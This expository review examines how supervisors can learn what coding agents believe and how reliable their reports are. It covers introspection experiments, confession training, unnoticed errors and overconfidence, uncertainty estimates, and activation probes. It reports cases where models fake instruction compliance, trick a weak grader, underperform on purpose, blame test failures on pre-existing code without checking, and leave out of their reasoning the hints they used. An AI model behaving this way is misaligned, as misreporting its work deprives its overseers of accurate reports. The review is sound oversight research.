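To find out whether the requests themselves affect the agent, Sapunov compared three conditions. In one, the agent wrote a map every three actions and kept it in context. In another, it wrote a single map at the end. In the last, it wrote a map every three actions, but the harness then removed each map from the context. These were the final F1 scores for links:

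| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Regular maps, kept in context | 0.676 | 0.469 |
| One map at the end | 0.538 | 0.480 |
| Regular maps, removed from context | 0.464 | 0.401 |

Keeping the maps raised Codex's score by 0.138, presumably because it used them as notes. The maps can also change what the agent does next. On one project, a more structured request exposed gaps in Codex's map. Codex then opened four more files, which raised its score from 0.392 to 0.636. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't find more links when it kept its maps, but its score on the project's rules rose from 0.273 to 0.516.

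Both models did worst when the harness discarded the maps. Sapunov's explanation is that writing a map takes up attention and context without helping the agent if the map is then discarded. A harness developer who discards an agent's answers to avoid influencing it might therefore make it perform worse. If the developer keeps the answers in context, the agent performs better, but the developer can no longer observe how it would have behaved without being asked. A mistake in a map that stays in context might also mislead the agent later, though the benchmark doesn't measure this.

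These numbers are rough. Sapunov ran each model once on each of three projects, and Codex's scores in the single-map condition differed between projects by about 0.25, more than the average gain from keeping the maps. The projects are synthetic, share one basic design and have uninformative file names such as `mod_a.py`. The published tests also cover only how an agent builds an understanding of the code. The framework can change the code partway through and check whether the agent updates its map, but Sapunov leaves that test to future work, so the scores don't show whether asking would reveal outdated beliefs.

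### Whether a self-report reflects the model's state

A supervisor may also want to know things that can't be learned from the code, such as why the agent gave up on a fix or whether it had doubts. A model can answer such questions plausibly without introspecting, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts.

Anthropic first published experiments on this problem in October 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report of its own state must be accurate. The report must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would produce a different report. This influence must operate inside the model, not through the model rereading text it has written. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state before reporting it, which Lindsey could test only indirectly.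 A model that says "love" because something pushed it towards that word doesn't meet this last condition.

Lindsey planted concepts in Claude models to control what there was for them to report. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked about that word and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

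Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Adding the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more yes answers, so the injections weren't simply making the model agreeable. But Lindsey had told these models what to look for. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

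In another experiment, Lindsey put a random word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the model's activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason for it. So a self-report can depend on the model's internal state and still be false.

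Later experiments suggest that models can notice a disturbance more easily than they can identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts in two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Some of the detections are also doubtful, because at one of the settings where the model detected injections well, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

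The models may be detecting anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials where they left the activations unchanged and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Llama still performed near chance when it could choose "manipulated prompt" as an answer.

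Models can also fail to report a disturbance they have registered. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), whose contributors include Anthropic researchers, traces detection in the open model Gemma 3 27B to two groups of internal features. One group responds to the disturbance and suppresses the other, which produces a "no" by default. When the researchers removed the part of the activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They think models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. A "no" from a commercial model may therefore be partly a product of its training.

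*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these experiments, compares a model's answers with a probe's. The researchers disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining the model reached 89.6%, nearly closing the gap. But when the researchers made the disturbance a few layers later, the finished model got only 37.7% right. A probe could also locate the sentence better than chance in an untrained network. The researchers think a model that passes such a test may be reading an easily available trace without having broader access to its own workings.

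Training can make self-reports more accurate without making them depend on the state they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal quantities such as the activation of one neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but many didn't change to match when the researchers replaced the neuron's value during a run. The models had learned to work out the usual value from other cues, which the researchers call causal bypass. Also training the models on replaced values removed most of the problem. Similarly, an agent might learn to report that it has checked its work in situations where such reports are usually true, whether or not it has.

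Researchers still disagree about whether models have privileged access to their own behavior, meaning access that an outside observer lacks. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from a new benchmark that frontier models do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more recent review, finds such access possible on certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. It cites models that were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models.

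This dispute may matter less to a supervisor of coding agents than it seems. Most of these experiments involved an artificial disturbance inside the model. An agent working in the wrong directory has no such disturbance to detect, because its false belief fits everything else in its context. Many useful questions also don't require introspection. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical account on which people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. An agent can likewise answer a question about the codebase by looking at the code in its context. Its answer then shows roughly what it would act on, whether or not it can observe its own activations. Introspection matters more for questions about motives or doubts that the agent never wrote down.

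### Training models to confess

A model that can report a fault may still not do so, because developers usually train models with a reward that depends on how good the answer looks, and admitting failure can lower that reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated. Scoring the confession also doesn't require knowing in advance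 whether the main answer broke the rules.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess would be higher. If it broke instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

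*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might not cheat on the confession too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking has the higher expected reward. In the confession, the model could try to fool the grader again with the same 50% chance of success, or it could show how it cheated, which is easy to do and easy to verify. If showing this convinces the grader more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly all of its violations.

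This argument holds only if the model knows what it did. An agent that mistakenly built a website in the wrong directory has no cheating to admit. OpenAI found that almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized its mistake. The company calls such errors typically benign, which is reasonable if the worry is deception, but they are the main problem for a supervisor worried about lost understanding. The grader can easily verify an admission, but verifying a statement that nothing went wrong is about as hard as checking the whole answer.

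In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions from before and after a newer round of training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it more often listed the behavior as a failure to meet a specific objective and less often expressed uncertainty about whether it had happened. The exception was a test for deliberate underperformance, where the model admitted to giving wrong answers but often left out the motive.

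A confession might help indirectly with lost understanding. An agent that had lost an instruction during compaction would probably leave it out of the list of instructions in its confession, and the user could notice the omission even though the agent couldn't. This use is speculative and requires the user to read the list.

### Mistakes that agents don't notice

Coding agents seem to notice very few of their own earlier mistakes. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 programming features to build, each in two to ten stages taken from the histories of real projects. In one task, the agent first adds a function that starts a run, then adds another that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and then makes the feature accept files. The agent works in a single session, building each stage on whatever code it has already written. Hidden tests check every stage,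 but the agent never sees the results.

The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features. Agents got a stage's new behavior right 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had succeeded but only 22.6% of the time when it had failed, mostly because they were then building on broken code.

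In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The rate was at least 90% for every agent. Agents noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Three language models made these judgements by reading the trajectories, and a human reviewer agreed with them in 56 of 60 sampled stages. This method can't detect whether a model registered an error internally without showing it in its messages or actions.

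Wang and colleagues recorded whether agents noticed and repaired errors, but not whether they told the user about them. Still, an agent can't knowingly disclose an error it hasn't noticed, so even one that disclosed every error it knew of would have left nearly all of these errors unreported.

The agents' own tests barely predicted whether their work would pass the hidden tests. Of the stages that ended with a passing test, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for new behavior, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a passing test passed the hidden ones. The researchers examined 60 cases in which an agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 34 of them, a specification the agent had received stated the expected behavior outright, and the agent had tested its own misreading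 of it.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent declared that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. The agent had first run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of these explanations were probably correct, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests. But a supervisor who reads that a failure already existed should check the trajectory to see whether the agent ran the test on the starting code.

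### Sincere reports and accurate reports

A report is sincere if it matches what the agent believes, and accurate if it matches the facts. The fabricated successes that Zhao and colleagues describe may have been neither. If asked at step 10, the agent that built the website in the wrong directory would presumably have said, sincerely but wrongly, that it was working in the project's repository.

Confession training targets sincerity, so it can give a model a reason to reveal what it knows but can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. A sincere mistake is also harder to catch than a lie in some ways. If an agent lies about having run the tests, its trajectory will show no such run. But the website agent's belief was consistent with everything it had seen before step 23. Asking it again, or asking whether it was sure, would probably have produced the same answer.

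Asking for the evidence behind a belief is likely to be more useful. If the supervisor had asked the website agent which output showed that it was in the repository, the agent would have had nothing to point to and might then have checked. The supervisor can also check the evidence without relying on the agent's judgement. The agent could still misread the evidence, as FeatureArc's agents misread their specifications, and after compaction it might no longer have the original output.

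### Visible reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act, and this text can contain doubts and assumptions missing from the final message. In the letter with the false word counts, the model wrote in its reasoning, "We should approximate but may not be exact". Anyone who read this would have known to count the words, without asking the model for a confession.

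Barak and colleagues regard visible reasoning and confessions as complementary. Confessions follow a fixed structure, so they may miss a problem nobody thought to ask about, which the model might mention in passing in its reasoning. In many of their tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, although the confession sometimes helped. Some of those tests were about whether a hint or a bias had influenced the model, which confessions are not designed to report. The researchers expect tests for cheating to be a fairer comparison.

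An agent's reasoning can also omit information that influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. An agent may therefore be relying on an assumption that doesn't appear in its reasoning.

Reasoning text may also become poorer evidence as models change. Barak and colleagues raise the possibility that future architectures or training methods will make it less legible, and a model might also solve a hard problem without writing out any reasoning. A supervisor could then miss a false assumption that the agent had no need to write down, even though it wasn't hiding anything. Confessions may be more reliable, since OpenAI found that they still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its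 answer. But a confession would also leave out an assumption that the agent didn't know it was making.

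## Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed

A supervisor can also ask an agent for a single number, its chance of completing the task. The number is easy to get, and someone overseeing twenty runs could use it to decide which to check first. But agents' estimates are usually much too high, and often nearly as high for runs that fail as for runs that succeed.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call this number P(IS), for "probability that I succeed". For a task $t$, a model $M$ and the information $\mathcal{I}$ available at the time of asking, it is

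$$P(\text{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Before a run, $\mathcal{I}$ contains the task description and perhaps the existing code. During the run it also contains the prefix, and afterwards it contains the finished work. Success normally means passing a benchmark's hidden tests, so an agent that ignored an instruction no test covers could still predict its success perfectly.

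During a run, an agent can estimate whether its latest step was correct or whether the run will eventually succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the second kind of estimate, defined as the probability $P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $Y$ is 1 if the run eventually succeeds. The final outcome is easy to score, but it is often unclear whether a single step was correct because long tasks have many valid routes to a solution. In the paper, the agent writes this estimate as a number from 0 to 100 alongside every action.

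### Estimates before, during and after a run

Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, running on the same model as the agent doing the task, estimated the chance of success. It could read the project but not run code or tests. Before the run, it saw only the task and the project. During the run, it read the trajectory after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and afterwards it reviewed the finished patch. In a variant of the final review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

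| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

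Almost every estimate was too high. On tasks the agent failed, 62% of the estimates put its chance of success at 70% or higher, while on tasks it solved, only 11% put it below 30%. A supervisor who relied on these estimates would approve many broken patches and rarely reject a good one.

A supervisor who ignored the agent and always guessed the model's average success rate would have a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores for the agent's own estimates, made before or after the run, were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. So anyone who knew the model's track record on similar tasks would have made better predictions without asking the agent.

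Seeing the finished patch didn't make the estimates better at separating successful runs from failed ones. The AUROC fell from 0.62 before the run to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but one would expect seeing the actual answer to produce a large improvement, and there is no sign of one.

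Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix required the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which it couldn't look up. The patch failed, but the agent that saw it had found the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success.

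The estimates made during the run fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs, by 46 percentage points compared with 38. Perhaps the reviewer was reacting to the work being unfinished. A harness that stopped Claude whenever its estimate dropped below 20% would have stopped many runs that were going to succeed.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

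The prompt that told the reviewer to search for bugs gave the best calibration of those tested on finished patches. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The prompt also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The prompt could improve calibration by helping the reviewer find real faults, or just by lowering every estimate, which helps whenever the estimates start out too high. With GPT, it seems to have just lowered the estimates. They fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, and AUROC didn't improve. Mathematically rescaling the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than the new prompt achieved, without the extra cost.

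For the other two models, the prompt may have revealed real faults. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, though neither change is statistically significant. Another failed patch added a field to a list of data to fetch in the software behind the Open Library website. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer searching for bugs saw that a later function would leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

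Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models were simply favoring their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The ratings were overconfident for every combination of reviewer and patch writer, so using a reviewer from another company would probably not fix the overconfidence.

### Estimates from the agent doing the work

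In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at tasks. They began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task, then tried to solve it in a separate session. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model that could reason first might solve the whole task before giving its estimate.

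All the models overestimated their success rate, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and they seemed to get better at ranking tasks by difficulty too. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did, so the trend doesn't guarantee that a Claude model will give a supervisor the best estimates.

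The researchers then tested whether experience of failure helps. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each earning it $1 if it solved the task and costing it $1 if it failed. The model had an even chance of being able to solve each task, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each attempt, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 initially accepted most contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. Being more selective let it use its existing ability to tell which tasks it could solve, though that ability hadn't improved. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and roughly broke even.

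The models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, after allowing for some aversion to risk. This suggests that these estimates reflect something that guides the models' behavior. An overconfident agent may therefore take on tasks it should refuse.

In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chances of success after every tool call, up to 70 times per task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks by their chance of success significantly better after submitting their answer than after their first step. Models with reasoning turned on did no better than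 the others.

The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. This helped separate the two groups early in a run, but the estimates in failing runs later caught up. For these models, an estimate from early in a run may therefore be more useful than one from just before the end.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimates fell during the run. Differences in models and tasks may have contributed, but another likely reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read its trajectory. If so, a supervisor should not compare numbers obtained in these two ways.

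### Newer models

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Results on newer models suggest that overconfidence has shrunk in some of them but has not disappeared.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models only the description of a command-line task and asked for their chance of solving it. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on an easier benchmark and 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was off by 38 and 41 points. The same estimate can mean very different things depending on the model. On one task, both models estimated 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

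*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) finds that commercial models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy on research questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it wasn't. In the harder condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave less than 90% confidence for only five of its 123 answers, and four of those were wrong. An answer that GPT-5.6 Sol gives with low confidence may therefore be worth checking, but a supervisor would rarely see one.

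A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Lin and colleagues gave the same 300 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. Each model could search for information over up to six steps and estimated its chance of success at every step. Gemini answered 72% of the questions correctly and Qwen 66%, but Gemini was overconfident at every step, and its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 compared with 0.125).

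Lin and colleagues also tested two small open models on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chances by 12 points on average in the first ten steps and overestimated them by 42 in the last ten. Most successful runs had finished by then, so most of the rest were failing, and the agent hadn't lowered its estimate nearly enough. These opposite errors partly cancel out when averaged over the whole run, so a developer should check calibration separately for early and late steps.

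Agents do not overrate themselves in every respect. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents, including ones running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict how long tasks would take them. Their predictions were mostly too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their work will take.

### Estimating uncertainty without asking

There are other ways to estimate an agent's chance of success, and they don't all require the agent to state a number.

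Token probabilities come from the way a model generates text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and then it picks one. If the tokens of a short command had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole command would be their product, 0.36. Longer commands get lower products, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

$$\left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\right)^{1/L}$$

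Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. The result is about 0.71 in the example. These numbers take no extra model calls to compute, but Oh and colleagues point out that most leading commercial models don't consistently provide them. The numbers also measure how predictable the wording is, not whether it is right. An agent that could fix a bug equally well in two ways may assign a low probability to each, and an agent in the wrong directory may assign its next command a probability near 1.

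Another method is to run the agent several times on the same task and check whether the runs agree. For a factual question, the answers can be compared directly, but an agent can fix the same bug with different code each time. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tried several comparisons. One measures the overlap in the types of action used in each run. If the agent searched, edited and tested in one run but only searched and edited in another, the runs share two of three types, for a score of 2/3. Another has a separate model read two trajectories and judge whether they reached the same outcome.

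Agreement can mislead when every run makes the same mistake. GPT-4o mini solved only 11% of one set of customer-service tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other. The AUROC for agreement was 0.34, meaning failed runs tended to agree more than successful ones.

A model can also judge a finished run from its transcript. It can state a probability of success, or researchers can ask whether the run succeeded and read off the probability it assigns to the token "True". The judge can be the agent's own model or a different one, and its accuracy depends heavily on its ability. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 100 tasks 32 times, then asked judges to pick the attempt most likely to be correct. Random picks would have been right 42% of the time, and a perfect judge's picks 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's picks were right 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. On one task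 from a harder benchmark, only one of the 32 attempts was correct, but Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 as successes.

### From steps to a whole run

Token probabilities and many other scores apply to one step at a time, so researchers need a rule for combining them into a score for the whole run. The usual choices are to multiply the step scores, average them, take the lowest or use only the last. Suppose a run has twenty steps and the agent is 95% confident in each one. The table shows the score each rule gives, and how it changes if confidence in step 8 drops to 40%.

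| Rule | All steps at 95% | Step 8 at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 15% |
| Average | 95% | 92% |
| Minimum | 95% | 40% |
| Last step | 95% | 95% |

The average score hardly changes when one step looks doubtful, and the last score doesn't change at all. The minimum drops sharply but doesn't reflect how many other steps could fail. Only the product accounts for the number of steps, so it may mainly track the length of the run.

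The 36% comes from $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. This assumes that the run succeeds only if every step does, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. Agents often violate both assumptions, because they can recover from errors and their steps depend on shared beliefs about the task.

The success rate of a whole run can depend heavily on whether errors at different steps occur together. Suppose an agent understands a twenty-step task in 95% of runs and gets every step right, but misunderstands it in the other 5% and gets every step wrong. Each step is right in 95% of runs, and 95% of runs succeed. If each step instead fails in a different 5% of runs, each is still right 95% of the time, but every run contains exactly one failure and none succeeds. So 95% accuracy on each step is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 95% for whole runs.

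If success requires every step to be right, the correct calculation is

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ is right} \mid \text{all earlier steps were right})$$

For the agent that misunderstands 5% of tasks, the first factor is 0.95 and all the others are 1. Step scores usually don't provide these conditional probabilities, because an agent that has made an unnoticed error scores its next step as if nothing had gone wrong.

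Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in the household tasks, where a planning program checked whether each step had moved the agent further from its goal. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's actual success rates for each step predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong steps after 20 steps, but the actual share was 62%. After 50 steps, the predicted share was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The predictions were too low because good steps tended to occur together in the same runs.

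Multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each step can easily give an estimate that is too optimistic. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four separate questions, its calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over a chain. In the one condition where errors were clearly related, overconfidence in the single answers contributed about ten times as much to the error as the relationship between errors did. A developer who wants to use the product should probably correct the confidence scores for individual steps first.

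The other rules are not reliable either. Bouchard and Chauhan applied four of them to the token probabilities of two models on the same telephone-company support tasks and got these AUROCs:

| Step used for the run's score | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Average of all steps | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Lowest step | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Last step | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The average was the best rule for one model and worse than guessing for the other. The numbers are imprecise, especially for GPT-4o mini, which solved only 12 tasks. Still, a developer would need labelled runs of the same model on similar tasks to choose a rule, and a rule chosen for one model may rank another model's runs backwards.

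### How the methods compare

Bouchard and Chauhan's August 2026 paper has the broadest comparison of these methods for agents. They tested five models on 478 tasks that involved calling software tools or serving simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. For the methods that compare runs, they ran the agent three more times on each task.

| Method | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
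|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The agent's model judges its own transcript | One model call | 0.69 |
| Compare final messages | Three more runs | 0.60 |
| Compare types of action | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| A second model judges whether runs had the same outcome | Three more runs and three short calls | 0.69 |

Running the agent three more times roughly quadruples the cost of a task, and the best method that uses these extra runs beats a single review of the transcript by only about 0.01. This difference means little, because the margin of error for a single model and task set was typically about 0.10. The averages also favor methods with several versions, since they include only the version that did best for each model and task set. Token probabilities had the most versions and still did poorly. In 91 of 240 combinations of model, task set and version, they ranked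 runs worse than chance.

Having the model review its own transcript therefore seems the best first choice for most supervisors, but it isn't dependable on every task. The probability of "True" had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 on the tool-calling tasks and between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. Comparing runs worked better for most models on the airline tasks, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, so it may be worth the extra runs when a mistake would be serious and the agent can safely repeat the task.

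Results are similar on simpler question-answering tasks. The 2026 paper *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared methods of judging whether GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 difficult science questions were correct. Agreement between repeated answers correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. But stated confidence was better for deciding which questions to skip, and no method was reliable by itself.

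*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, September 2026) presents a cheaper alternative for coding agents. A small open model reads the agent's recent output and measures how surprising each token is. A simple classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the agent's next piece of code will run without an error. This works even if the agent's developer keeps its token probabilities secret. On SWE-bench Verified, the method had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. Most of this gain came from training the small model on earlier agent runs; without that training, the AUROC was 0.61. A classifier trained on the agent's own token probabilities reached 0.82.

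Those figures are not directly comparable with the others, because code can run without an error and still do the wrong thing. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory ran a command that failed silently, and this method would have counted the command as a success. Grotov and Malykh also used their predictions to block risky actions and make the agent plan again. Execution errors fell from 21% to 15% and the agent used 14% fewer tokens, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 49% to 44%.

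### What one number leaves out

Suppose that at step 10 the website agent had estimated its chance of success at 60%. Its supervisor would have had some reason to look at the run, but no reason to suspect the directory more than the page design or the server settings, and so would have had to search the whole run for the problem.

The right response also depends on why the agent is unsure. Lin and colleagues note that the agent should ask the user what they meant if a request is ambiguous, but look up any fact it lacks. If a tool gives unreliable results, the agent can repeat the query or check another source. An estimate of 60% could come from any of these problems, so the supervisor can't tell from it whether to answer a question, supply a document or repair a tool.

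A written reason can supply some of this information. In the Open Library case, the supervisor could tell from the 25% estimate that the patch was probably wrong, and from the reviewer's explanation which function would leave out the new field. A programmer could check that function in a minute. The reason may be wrong, but it is easier to check than a percentage.

When an agent states its confidence at every step, the lowest number does not reliably point to the step that goes wrong, because agents are often confident in that step. In the household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that the two models' stated confidence in the first wrong step of a run averaged 86% and 84%.

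## Reading the state of the code from a model's activations

Unlike asking an agent for an estimate, reading its activations with a probe doesn't interrupt it or add to its context. Probes can already detect fairly well whether an agent's code is correct at a given moment. A supervisor also needs to know whether the agent is mistaken about its code, but researchers have barely tested whether probes can detect that.

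### Building a probe

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, built probes for coding agents in four steps:

1. They recorded activations while an agent worked. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 40 in this case, and each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In these models the list has 2,048 numbers. The researchers saved it for every fifth token the agent wrote, at five of the layers.
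2. They labelled each recorded moment. After every edit, software ran the tests on that version of the code, and every moment up to the next edit got the result as its label.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each of the 2,048 numbers.
4. They tested the probe on tasks that were not in its training data.

If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of numbers at one moment, the probe's estimate is

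$$p(\text{code passes} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the list had only three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 2, and training had produced the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.4 and a constant of −0.3. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the probe would give the code a 62% chance of passing.

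Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might compute something from the activations that the model had not computed. A linear probe succeeds only if a weighted sum of the activations can separate the two cases, which is why *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses one to look for errors in a model's reasoning.

The split by task matters because each task appears in up to ten runs. If runs of the same task were in both the training and test data, the probe could score well by recognizing a bug that the agent rarely fixes.

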